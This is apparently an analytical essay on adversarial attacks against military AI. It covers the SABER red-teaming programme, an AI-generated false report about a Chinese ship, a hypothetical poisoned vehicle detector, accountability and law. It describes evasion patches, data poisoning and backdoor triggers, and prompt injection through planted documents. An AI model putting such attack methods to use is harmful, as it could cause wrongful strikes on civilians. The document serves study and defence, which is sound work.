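Average-case reliability is how often a system is right on the inputs it typically receives. Worst-case reliability is how often it is right when an opponent chooses from all the inputs they can produce.

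Suppose testers photograph 1,000 military vehicles and a detector finds 950 of them, or 95%. Forty of the vehicles stood under netting at the edge of a wood, and the detector found only 2 of those, against 948 of the other 960. If each condition k makes up a share w_k of the trial and the detector finds a fraction a_k of the vehicles in it, the overall score is

$$\sum_k w_k a_k = 0.96 \times 0.9875 + 0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.95$$

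The testers set the shares when they decided where to take their pictures, but in a war the enemy sets them. If the enemy learns that the detector usually misses launchers under netting at the edge of a wood, and parks every launcher that way, the detector finds 5% of them, even though the model is unchanged and 95% was a correct result for the trial.

An enemy with enough woodland for only half his launchers lowers the detection rate to about 52%. If he doesn't know which conditions the detector handles badly, he can do little better than guess. A worst-case figure therefore needs a threat model, just as an attack success rate does.

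The testers in this example could have found the weakness by sorting their results by condition. A weakness to a specially designed patch is harder to find because no vehicle in an ordinary trial carries one, so the score stays at 95% whether the detector works on patched vehicles or fails every time. Increasing the trial from 1,000 photographs to 10,000 would cut the margin of error from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.4, but it wouldn't reveal the weakness because the added photographs also show vehicles without patches.

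Using many drones also protects a force less well against an opponent than against random errors. If 100 drones each look for a different truck, and each independently has a 5% chance of missing it, about five will miss, and the commander can plan for that. If every drone runs the same model and every truck carries a pattern that defeats it, nearly all the drones will miss at the same time, and the enemy can choose when.

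According to DARPA's *SABER*, a summary of the agency's programme for attacking its own side's battlefield AI, much of the work on robustness concerns natural drops in performance, such as those caused by a fast-changing environment. Withstanding an adversary who controls the input is a separate and harder problem, and good results under natural changes are little guide to how a system will perform under attack.

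### Six cases in six databases

A poor worst-case score does no harm until somebody attacks, so the next thing to establish is how often that happens. Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, tried to find out by searching six public databases in November 2023. Four of the databases cover AI and similar technologies, the largest with some 1,400 entries, and two cover cybersecurity in general. A case had to meet four criteria:

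- Incident: a reliable report describes a real event, not a hypothetical scenario or an unconfirmed allegation.
- Intrusion: somebody deliberately exploited a weakness.
- Impact: the event did demonstrable harm.
- Intelligence: the weakness lay in an AI component, not in the ordinary software around it.

Six cases met all four.

| Target | What the attackers did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Twitter bot that learned from its users | Provoked it into inflammatory replies | Users saw hate speech |
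| Facebook's fact-checking | Altered posts slightly to get past the filter | COVID-19 disinformation spread |
| remoteli.io, a Twitter bot | Used prompt injection | The bot followed strangers' instructions |
| TikTok's content moderation | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video | Users saw traumatising content |
| A Chinese local tax system | Got past face recognition by hijacking a camera | $77 million in fraudulent invoices |
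| PyTorch, a machine-learning library | Replaced a component with malicious code | An unknown number of users downloaded it |

None of the six cases involves armed forces. The PyTorch case also seems to fail the fourth criterion, because hiding malicious code in a software package exploits how programmers share software, not how a model learns or computes.

Another 27 cases fully met three criteria and partly met the fourth. Most of these were demonstrations by people who meant no harm. Eight more might have qualified, but the database entries had too little detail to tell. None of the cases in the three groups came from the two cybersecurity databases.

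Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations for the small count. Attackers may rarely exploit AI weaknesses. Victims may keep quiet, for instance to protect their reputation. Reports may exist outside these databases, or the keyword search may have missed reports that were in them. Tuovinen and Halunen assume that all four contributed, and conclude that the real-world impact is probably still small compared with that of traditional cyberattacks. They also suggest that criminals may not yet have found a good way to make money from attacks on AI.

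The suggestion about money is less convincing in defence, where a state may pay for an attack that earns nothing. The explanation about silence is more convincing there, because armed forces classify their failures and an enemy who has found a blind spot in a detector has good reason to save it for a war.

A small count is compatible with almost any number of attacks. Suppose victims notice half of all attacks, recognise half of those for what they are and publish a tenth of the ones they recognise, and that a search then finds half of the published reports. Six known cases would stand for

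$$\frac{6}{0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.5} = 480$$

If victims published one in a thousand instead of one in ten, the same six would represent 48,000. These fractions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The criteria would also exclude most of the military evidence so far. The Russian crews who painted stripes on their trucks probably meant to mislead a model, but nobody has shown that a striped truck survived because of its paint, so the case doesn't meet the impact criterion. Such strict criteria are useful for establishing harm, but they make the count a poor measure of how often opponents attempt attacks. The search was also done two years before the Pentagon gave its staff language models through GenAI.mil, so it provides little evidence about prompt injection in military use.

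### Attacking one's own vehicles

Even if armed forces can't count real attacks, they can have a red team stage attacks with the system owner's consent. For conventional cybersecurity, the US Defense Department has a set procedure that starts with working out a system's security requirements and ends with an assessment in which testers act as the enemy. According to a DARPA slide (2025), AI security has no equivalent phases.

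DARPA concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). RAND's desert drive with a patched Jeep was closer to field conditions, but it too gave the attackers complete knowledge of the models. Fielded systems could be much safer than the laboratory results suggest, or an enemy could combine several weak attacks into a serious one.

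SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to reduce this uncertainty. It is a 24-month programme to build a model AI red team and have it attack autonomous ground vehicles and rotary-wing drones that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, lists four kinds of technique: adversarial AI, cyber intrusion, electronic warfare and physical objects such as printed patches.

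DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) sets out the rules for the tests. The red team must design its attack and also deliver it to the target, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a patch where the vehicle will pass. It may use a cyber intrusion to gain access, but only effects on the AI count. It must consider several sensors at once, which for the ground vehicle may include cameras, lidar, radar and GPS. If it poisons data, the defenders may not train on it. DARPA also plans to measure how much an attack changes the decisions of the person supervising the vehicle.

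The team will work with four levels of access to the model: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Hidden-box presumably means that the team cannot query the model. Comparing these levels may be the most valuable part of the design. Zhang and colleagues compared attackers with different levels of knowledge only on small pictures of everyday objects. The same comparison on a military vehicle would show how much protection secrecy gives in practice.

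Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, thinks that testers have concentrated too much on the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other points that an enemy could attack, including the sensors, the data pipeline, the communication links and the surroundings. According to the article, the programme starts with four months of planning, followed by nine months with four exercises on ground vehicles. The team then repeats those exercises with drones and finally writes up tactics and lessons.

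Each exercise lasts about a week, so eight of them provide roughly 56 days of testing on two kinds of vehicle. That is enough to find serious weaknesses but not to rule them out. If the red team tries one method 30 times on one vehicle and never succeeds, the method's true success rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, because an attack with that rate has a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row. This limit applies only to that method and that vehicle.

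DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, which would put the programme in its ground-vehicle stage in autumn 2026. So far, more information has come out about contracts than about findings. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million contract, and the software company Kitware announced a $4 million contract for work on physical attacks. The results may not be made public, since the programme is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish anything.

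DARPA limits SABER to "discriminative" AI, meaning models that classify or detect, so the program excludes language models. It tells prospective contractors to expect small models. Bastian argues that industry already red-teams language models but neglects the older kind of machine learning that steers a vehicle, which is a fair reason for the choice. But a company's tests of its chatbot for public use don't cover how it performs on a classified network, with military documents and against military adversaries.

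The red team will tell the defenders what it found, but the programme does not fund work to make their systems more robust. The programme does include methods for attacking an enemy's AI-enabled drones, so the same toolkit could serve as both a test and a weapon. This gives DARPA another reason to keep it secret.

DARPA says that no well-developed capability exists for assessing AI systems already in the field. It intends to pass SABER's methods to the Pentagon's operational test office, which checks whether equipment works under realistic conditions, as well as to Cyber Command and an Army office that simulates threats. To make the testing routine, those organisations would need enough cleared specialists to repeat it whenever engineers retrain a model, because earlier results may not hold for the new version.

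### What doubt does to a crisis

An untested weakness can also threaten strategic stability before anyone exploits it. RAND Europe used five scenarios to study this in its September 2026 report on adversarial AI for the British Foreign Office. RAND's companion study, *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating.

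RAND's report argues that if allies and adversaries think an enemy could disable Britain's military AI, British defence becomes less credible to both, even if the weakness isn't real. A defence ministry can't easily answer such doubts, because publishing test results might reassure allies but would also show an enemy where to look for weaknesses.

RAND also finds that adversarial AI may give attackers an advantage over defenders. One reason, according to the European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, is that attacking a system often takes less expertise and money than designing and training it, and making the system more resilient often reduces its performance. This is plausible for prompt injection, where an attacker can publish documents almost for free, but less convincing for hiding a vehicle from a distant camera, as the Jeep trial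 showed.

The danger of confusing a malfunction with an attack can be put into numbers. Suppose officers think there is a 10% chance that somebody is attacking their system. An attack would produce a certain failure 90% of the time, and without one the system fails in the same way 5% of the time. When the failure occurs, the chance that it is an attack is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%$$

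If the system fails on its own 20% of the time, the figure drops to 33%, so officers are more likely to dismiss a real attack as another glitch. Average-case reliability therefore has some value against an opponent, because an attack is easier to recognise when the system seldom fails by itself.

But the answer also depends heavily on what the officers believed beforehand. If a crisis has already led them to put the chance of an attack at 50%, the same failure of the more reliable system makes them about 95% sure. Two governments could therefore reach opposite conclusions from identical logs, and the one that already feared an attack would be more likely to retaliate.

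Defenders who correctly identify an attack may still blame the wrong attacker. RAND adds that the spread of attack techniques to non-state groups makes attribution even harder.

The most serious finding is that a country could mistake an attack on its conventional forces for the start of a nuclear strike. Some command, control and communications networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an enemy who means only to blind a conventional air-defence system might hit the nuclear side by accident. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, sees a risk even where AI is kept out of nuclear systems, because military AI may leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and an opaque recommendation from a decision-support system can bias them towards acting.

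All this rests on scenarios, which can show how an attack might lead to escalation but not how likely that is. Nobody has yet published a case in which an adversarial attack on military AI caused an international crisis.

In an Atlantic Council study, *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks, but that the consequences differ once NATO relies on these systems to see, decide and act. She also finds that escalation will depend on the target, the damage and the casualties, not on whether a weapon uses AI. Workshop participants who considered an AI-enabled drone attack in the Baltic region preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, and judged a nuclear electromagnetic pulse over NATO territory politically unacceptable.

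Her experts also named the four actions an adversary would most likely take against military AI: blinding sensors, spreading misinformation that confuses the algorithms, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Only spreading misinformation is clearly an adversarial attack in the sense used here. The others would also work against many systems that use no machine learning. The experts considered people the most vulnerable part of an AI system, ahead of data, algorithms and computing power, because phishing can deceive them and they lose skills they delegate to machines.

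The claim that these attacks are "nothing new in kind" is persuasive about what attackers want, since spying, deception and disruption are all old aims. It is much weaker about how the attacks work. An enemy can poison a model or inject instructions by publishing text, without breaking into anything, and engineers can't simply patch the flaw. If the risks were the same in practice, the Pentagon's existing cyber tests would cover them, and DARPA would have little need to invent a new procedure.

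Kunertova and RAND agree most closely on ambiguity. Both warn that complex AI systems will have accidents of their own, which makes it hard to tell foreign interference from a system failure. In the spring of 2026, the US military nearly faced the consequences of confusing the two.

### The ship that was not carrying nuclear parts

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely. The officials found that a chatbot had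 misidentified the cargo, and they called off the operation.

An analyst at Special Operations Command had given the chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and came to the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders received it like any other report and treated it as accurate.

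The account comes from four anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Some details have become more definite in the retelling. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says the ship was taking the parts to Iran, but NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not say where the ship was going.

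Nobody has suggested that an opponent caused the error, so on the available evidence it was not an attack. But an opponent who wanted American troops to board a Chinese ship could have tried to produce the same report. The obvious method would have been to plant a forged cargo record or a hidden instruction to the chatbot in the open sources, which outsiders can write. In either case, the commanders would have received the same neatly formatted page.

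Telling these possibilities apart would take time, and the aircraft were already flying. Investigators would need the documents that the chatbot read, the analyst's questions and the exact version of the model. The documents might contain a planted record or instruction. If all of them were genuine and the model made the same mistake when asked again, an ordinary error would be the more likely explanation, though a model with poisoned training data could behave the same way.

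Officials only needed to find out that the claim about the cargo was wrong, not why, to stop the operation. This kind of check can work against both errors and attacks, but it has to use evidence that the chatbot didn't use, or at least the original documents. A second chatbot reading the same forged record would probably confirm the mistake.

Such checks seem to depend on the people involved. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the government's AI systems said there is no single standard for verifying the systems' output. CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before. In this case, the report was checked again shortly before troops were due to board a foreign ship. A false report that only moved a vessel up a watch list, whether caused by an error or an attack, might never be rechecked.

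## Democratic accountability for systems that can be manipulated

The public learned about the Chinese ship from anonymous officials who spoke to CNN months after the operation. Citizens of a democracy shouldn't need a leak to find out why their armed forces nearly boarded a foreign vessel, who relied on the report and what has changed since. Those questions are hard to answer even after an honest mistake, and harder if an opponent may have manipulated the software.

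### What accountability is

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a superior, court, parliament or audit office. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an auditor who exposes waste usually can't punish anybody, but parliament can press the minister, who can press the agency.

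Responsibility, unlike accountability, doesn't require a forum. An officer who helped cause a wrongful strike is responsible for it even if nobody asks him about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and a contractor can settle a claim without explaining anything to anyone. Transparency means making information available, which Bovens treats as only a precondition of accountability because publishing a document doesn't oblige any forum to examine it.

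A committee can hold an agency to account in private. This is democratic only if voters can judge the committee, so they need to know at least that it questioned the agency and whether any action followed.

### How an attack could defeat it

The argument that attacks weaken accountability runs as follows. A forum can't hold anyone to account for a bad outcome unless it finds out why it happened. An attack on a model may leave no trace that distinguishes it from a fault, and in defence, secrecy keeps much of the evidence from the forum. The forum therefore can't blame the right people or make them fix the actual cause.

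A forum does not always need to know the cause. Olsen (2015), quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes "establishing facts and assigning causality" in his description of accountability. But Bovens's definition concerns conduct, which a forum can often judge without settling the cause. If an agency never checked where a detector's training pictures came from, a committee can criticise it for that, whether an enemy or a careless labeller caused the fatal error.

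The cause of a failure matters more for dividing blame between the agency and an enemy, and for choosing the repair. Adding training images of snow will help a detector that fails in winter, but it won't stop a supplier's employee from corrupting the next batch of data.

Whether an attack leaves a trace depends on the type of attack and on which records are kept. Injected instructions remain in the document that carried them, if somebody keeps it. A deceptive pattern shows up in the stored image, but the opponent can quickly remove the pattern itself, as Kwik (2024) notes in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of countermeasures against military AI. Poisoning is harder to trace because software that scans finished models for backdoors is unreliable.

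Investigators who still have the training data can test a suspicion of poisoning directly. Suppose they suspect 250 pictures, so they train ten copies of the model with those pictures and ten without. Nine of the first ten repeat the fatal error, and none of the others do. If the pictures made no difference, chance would produce that split only about once in 17,000 tries. This is good evidence that the pictures caused the error, which is enough to decide on a repair, but it doesn't show that anyone mislabelled them on purpose. The test is practical only for a fairly small model, since few agencies could afford to retrain a large language model twenty times.

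When a trace is missing, it is often because someone decided earlier not to keep the data or the logs. A forum can hold someone to account for that decision even if the cause of the outcome stays unknown.

### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that national security decisions already sit in a black box because classification hides them from outsiders. Adding AI puts a second box inside the first, so even the officials who make the decisions can't fully understand the recommendations they rely on.

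Patel (2025) describes practical obstacles to oversight in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book. Government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know whether analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. The ship's case illustrates this, because the report looked like any other. Deeks added in a March 2026 lecture that the main checks are reactive, according to Handrinos (2026) in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box*. Congress relies on the executive for information, and the courts must wait for a case and then tend to defer to the government.

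One reply is that democracies have dealt with secret matters for decades. Closed committees hear classified evidence, inspectors with security clearances can read logs, and some secrets turn out to be publishable. Patel gives the example of the US court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Congress required the government to review the court's important opinions for release, and the public learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programmes work and whether agencies had obeyed the rules.

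This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that secrecy makes oversight impossible, but it is weaker on the practical side. Patel points out that existing duties to notify Congress, such as those for covert action, assume a limited number of identifiable decisions, whereas an AI system for battlefield command may run day and night, so somebody has to decide which of its outputs to report. She also doubts that members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate these reports, and notes that the administration is cutting oversight personnel. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also criticizes cuts to agencies, but Patel works for the Brennan Center, so the two sources are hardly independent.

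An inspector with clearance to read every file still can't open the inner box in Deeks's metaphor, because looking at a million parameters won't reveal the reason for a label. The inspector can, however, change the input or retrain the model and see whether the answer changes. Such experiments are much more useful than the metaphor suggests, but they require engineers, computing power and the original data, which most committees don't have.

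### A poisoned detector and a struck pickup

Suppose a contractor trains a vehicle detector for drones on 100,000 pictures from a data supplier. An enemy has bribed someone at the supplier to add 250 pictures of white pickups with roof racks, labelled "military vehicle". A year later the detector marks a farmer's pickup as military with 94% confidence. A decision-support system adds it to a target list, an operator passes it on to a commander, the commander approves the strike, and four people die.

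The acceptance test would probably have missed the problem. Assume that the poisoned detector wrongly marks 1% of ordinary civilian vehicles as military, but 90% of white pickups with roof racks, and that 2 of the 4,000 civilian vehicles in the test were such pickups. A clean detector with the same 1% error rate would raise 40 false alarms on average. The poisoned one would raise

$$3{,}998 \times 0.01 + 2 \times 0.90 \approx 42$$

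The operator saw a label, a confidence figure and a picture of a pickup. Armed groups drive pickups too, so nothing in the picture contradicted the label, and he could not have known about the bribe. His superiors can ask how long he looked and whether he felt free to disagree. If he had to check 200 vehicles in an eight-hour shift, he had less than two and a half minutes for each, and whoever set that pace should answer for it. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003 with only 20. Cutting staff that much also leaves far fewer people to question a label. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that targets can be misidentified even when a human remains formally in control.

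The commander knew, or could have found out, that the strike depended on the detector. A military court or a superior can ask whether he sought a second source, such as an informant or tracking the pickup for longer, and if not, why. He could also have asked what the acceptance test covered, though he couldn't have discovered the poisoning himself.

Only the contractor could have examined the pictures before training. If its staff checked a random 1,000 of the 100,000, they had about a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 bad ones. They would probably have corrected the label and moved on, because large data sets always contain some mistakes. It therefore matters whether they recorded the error, looked for others like it and knew who had labelled the picture. But under the contract, the contractor answers to the agency, not directly to the legislature. Deeks herself, as quoted by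 Patel, warns that technology companies may be careless or untruthful about their training data, or refuse to share it.

The agency decided what to demand of the contractor, which tests to run and how long to keep the records. After the strike it controls most of the evidence, so an inspector or a committee has to ask it for the model version in use, the drone footage and the training pictures. Holding the agency accountable is also the best answer to the worry that no one will be blamed because so many people were involved. Even if each employee followed instructions, the agency gave those instructions, and under Bovens's definition an organisation can be the actor that must explain itself and face consequences.

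The legislature may learn that a strike killed four civilians but not that software proposed the target. It can question the agency, and voters can ask the legislature whether it required reports on such incidents and funded staff who understand them. Patel relays Deeks's suspicion that Congress may have little interest in such oversight, since both parties see AI as the key to competing with China.

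In this case a retraining test could identify the bad pictures, and the agency could discard them and change supplier. Blame would fall mostly on the enemy, the contractor and the agency, and much less on the operator. If the agency had deleted the training data, the committee could still criticise its record-keeping, but nobody could be sure the next detector was clean.

### "We were attacked" as an excuse

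Several of these people would benefit from blaming an attack, because the enemy won't appear before any committee and the evidence is probably secret. Kwik fears that both sides in a war may accuse each other of the attack and both deny responsibility. An agency can also have a motive to call a real attack a glitch, since this hides the weakness from the enemy and avoids embarrassment before the legislature.

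An attack is a poor excuse if the agency should have expected it. According to Kwik, the user of a system is responsible for manipulations that it could foresee and identify. A force that recklessly accepts unsafe training data is much easier to fault than one that took every reasonable precaution and still fell victim to a very sophisticated backdoor. A committee should therefore ask both whether the attack happened and what the agency had done about this type of attack beforehand. Test results and supplier checks dated before the strike are more convincing than an explanation written afterwards. The committee could also reasonably require whoever claims there was an attack to produce evidence of it, in closed session if necessary.

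The committee must then decide what to publish. If it announces that white pickups with roof racks confuse the detector, voters can understand the failure, but the enemy may exploit it before engineers replace the model. If it says nothing, voters have to trust that it did its job.

Splitting the report removes some of the difficulty. The committee could publish the number of deaths, the agency's failure to check its supplier and the penalties, and keep the pickups and roof racks secret until a repaired model is in service. An enemy would still learn that the agency neglects its supply chain. The value of that knowledge will vary from case to case, but it is less useful than knowing the trigger.

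### Who must take precautions when a system is deceived

The law of war defines an "attack" as an act of violence against an adversary, so an adversarial attack on a model is not necessarily an attack in the legal sense. If it is, the attacking side must verify its targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take all feasible precautions.

Deceiving enemy sensors is normally a lawful ruse, and the side that fires remains the attacker, just as it would if misdirection made its bomb miss. Kwik finds no binding rule specific to manipulated AI. The nearest guidance is the 2020 *Oslo Manual*, a non-binding expert text. It says that a hacker takes on the attacker's duties if he deliberately makes an enemy's weapon strike targets of his choice, strike civilians or fire indiscriminately. If he merely foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate,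 he may breach his general duties towards civilians, but the weapon's user apparently remains the attacker.

Kwik would go further and transfer the attacker's duties to the opponent whenever the harm was reasonably foreseeable. He reasons that even a careful user often can't detect the manipulation in time, and that civilians need somebody to weigh the risk to them. The table gives his conclusions.

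| What the opponent wants the system to do | Is the manipulation itself a legal attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its own side | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its shots on anything at all | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Become less accurate in general | If the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Overlook the opponent's troops | Generally no, though some would say yes if it seriously damages military operations |

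Kwik's historical example of wasted shots is the false intelligence Britain fed Germany in the Second World War, which led the Germans to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect the real targets and didn't want those homes destroyed.

Poisoning is less likely than other manipulations to count as an attack, because months may pass before the model is used and the poisoner can't know where that will be. A backdoor is more likely to count, since the opponent controls when the error occurs. The enemy in the pickup case falls between the two. He didn't choose the day or the place, but he taught a weapon to recognise ordinary pickups as military, so he could hardly have failed to foresee civilian deaths.

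Even if the opponent counts as the attacker, the force that fired must still monitor its systems, step in when they endanger civilians and make them resilient to manipulation. The force also keeps its own duties if the opponent breaks the law. The opponent has some duties too, even when the manipulation is only a ruse. The opponent may not use it if it will obviously send a weapon out of control in a crowded street, but doesn't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain.

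Civilians may also deceive a system, for example by wearing a pattern that protects them from surveillance cameras. By the same reasoning, someone who does this without intending or foreseeing violence has not attacked anyone. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a force to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the force is still responsible for verifying the person's status.

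The law is less settled on disguises. Using a pattern that makes a system classify soldiers as Red Cross staff might be perfidy, the prohibited feigning of protected status. Kwik leans towards the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, so the answer would depend on whether an operator believed the label.

Kwik admits that his proposal is hard to apply in practice because it depends on what the opponent knew and intended. That is hard to prove, particularly if the opponent has removed the pattern. He suggests inferring intent from the technique. For instance, a backdoor that fires on command is evidence that the opponent intended the result. Usually only the system's user can do that analysis, so Kwik also wants users to keep proper records, which a parliamentary committee would want for much the same reasons.

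### What legislatures and auditors can require

The US Congress has addressed attacks on military AI in several sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, in force since December 2025. AGORA reproduces two of these sections in full in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the Act's deadlines and gaps.

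| Section | What the Defense Department must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a security policy for AI, with standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and report to the armed services committees on gaps | Policy by mid-June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop security standards, covering data poisoning and tampering among other risks, and apply them to contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
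| 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess its major systems | June 2027 and January 2028 |
| 1061 | Notify Congress when it waives its rules on autonomous weapons | 30 days after each waiver |

Section 1512 names tampering, prompt injection, extraction and supply-chain attacks, which makes it harder for the department to claim that such an attack surprised it. The list isn't exhaustive, but it oddly omits evasion, the one attack an enemy can carry out using only paint. The section also doesn't require the department to publish its report, whereas a waiver notice under Section 1061 must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

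Much of this would not cover the pickup case. Section 1533 defines a major system as one with at least 500 users in the department a year, so a detector with 60 operators could escape the compulsory assessment. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems that only a few people use. The contractor rules under Section 1513 come closest to addressing the actual weakness, but the department must weigh them against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, and its January 2026 strategy strongly favours speed. Sections 1512 and 1061 don't require the department to tell Congress about an individual attack or a manipulated strike.

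One bill before the U.S. Congress would define AI incidents in defence, including any that the Secretary of Defense thinks require timely notice. Another, *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons. Neither is law. LawAI argues that because legislators can't anticipate every choice, the government should need Congress's approval before starting certain uses of AI. This would give legislators real power over those uses, but they would have to approve a system before anyone knew how opponents would attack it.

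Congress also has trouble finding out whether the department has complied. The same act required the department to set up a senior committee on future AI by 1 April, but no public document showed whether it had done so by the end of June 2026, according to Basumallik and colleagues. *Binders won't stop bullets*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, notes that the mid-June deadline for a first status report to Congress on the contractor rules has passed. It adds that the work deciding whether such a law has any effect happens out of sight, inside the executive branch.

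The act requires each intelligence agency to track the safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness of its AI, and orders testing standards for common uses, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. An earlier presidential memorandum let agencies waive its AI safeguards, and Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* observes that Congress neither closed nor endorsed that loophole. The Pentagon's inspector general can audit AI security on his own initiative. The Secretary of Defense may stop an audit that touches on operational plans or intelligence, but Congress then receives a notice. According to Legis1, the act also bars the department from eliminating certain cyber red teams without a certification to Congress. This at least protects some of the people who could find a weakness before an attacker does.

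Britain relies on general powers and appears to have no statute on the security of military AI. The Ministry of Defence published a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024 and can change it without asking Parliament. The National Audit Office has a legal right to the ministry's documents and can examine whether it spent money on AI security well, but not the merits of the policy. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees secret material under the Justice and Security Act 2013, but ministers can withhold some of it, and the committee's access to information about operations is limited. In its 2017 report on a drone strike in Syria, the committee complained that it had not seen key ministerial papers. The Commons Defence Committee, which would normally examine an ordinary military strike, can summon witnesses but has no statutory right to secret evidence.

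The EU AI Act does not fill the gap in Germany or the rest of the European Union, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Its rules for high-risk systems call for measures against data poisoning and deceptive inputs, which the pickup's detector lacked. A company that sells the same detector to the police can't rely on the exemption for that version, so a border patrol's model could face stricter legal requirements than one that helps to choose targets.

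The Bundestag has a stronger tool, because Germany's Basic Law gives its defence committee the powers of a committee of inquiry. A quarter of the committee's members can force an investigation, so the governing majority can't block one. The committee used these powers after a German colonel called in an American air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz in 2009, which killed many civilians. The man who had been defence minister at the time of the strike resigned from the cabinet before the inquiry began, over his ministry's handling of information about it. The committee could question a contractor's engineers about a poisoned detector in the same way, but the ministry would need to have kept the model and its training images.

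## Ethical design norms and the argument that they reduce risk

A defence ministry that keeps its models and training images can answer an inquiry after a failure, but it is less obvious that keeping them makes the next model harder to attack. The same doubt applies to every ethical design norm, meaning a requirement, justified by a moral value, on how people build or use a system.

### The principles

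*Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) lists the United States, Britain, Australia and NATO among those with their own AI principles for defence. The US Defense Department adopted five principles in February 2020. "Responsible" means that staff exercise appropriate judgement and answer for the system, and "equitable" means that they take deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. A system is "traceable" if the people who work with it understand it and can audit its data sources and design. "Reliable" requires the department to test a system's safety, security and effectiveness for defined uses, and "governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

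NATO followed in 2021 with six similar principles, and Britain's Ministry of Defence published five in 2022. Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, proposed another five with colleagues in 2021. The table groups the principles by subject, though the matches are approximate.

| Subject | United States | NATO | Britain | Taddeo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and justification | – | Lawfulness | – | Justified and overridable uses |
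| People who answer for the system | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility, human-centricity | Human moral responsibility |
| Understanding and records | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Just and transparent systems and processes |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Just and transparent systems and processes |
| Working as intended | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Reliable AI systems |
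| Control | Governable | Governability | – | Meaningful human control |

A subject marked with a dash may still be covered under another principle. Britain, for example, deals with human control under its principle of responsibility. The British directive JSP 936 turns the country's principles into duties for the people who run AI projects.

### A value, a procedure or a property

People use the word "norm" for a value an organisation states, a procedure it requires, or a technical property a system has. Traceability can be any of these. A ministry may declare that its systems shall be traceable. It may require suppliers to record who labelled each training picture. Or its engineers may be able to identify every picture used to train a given version of a detector, and who labelled each one.

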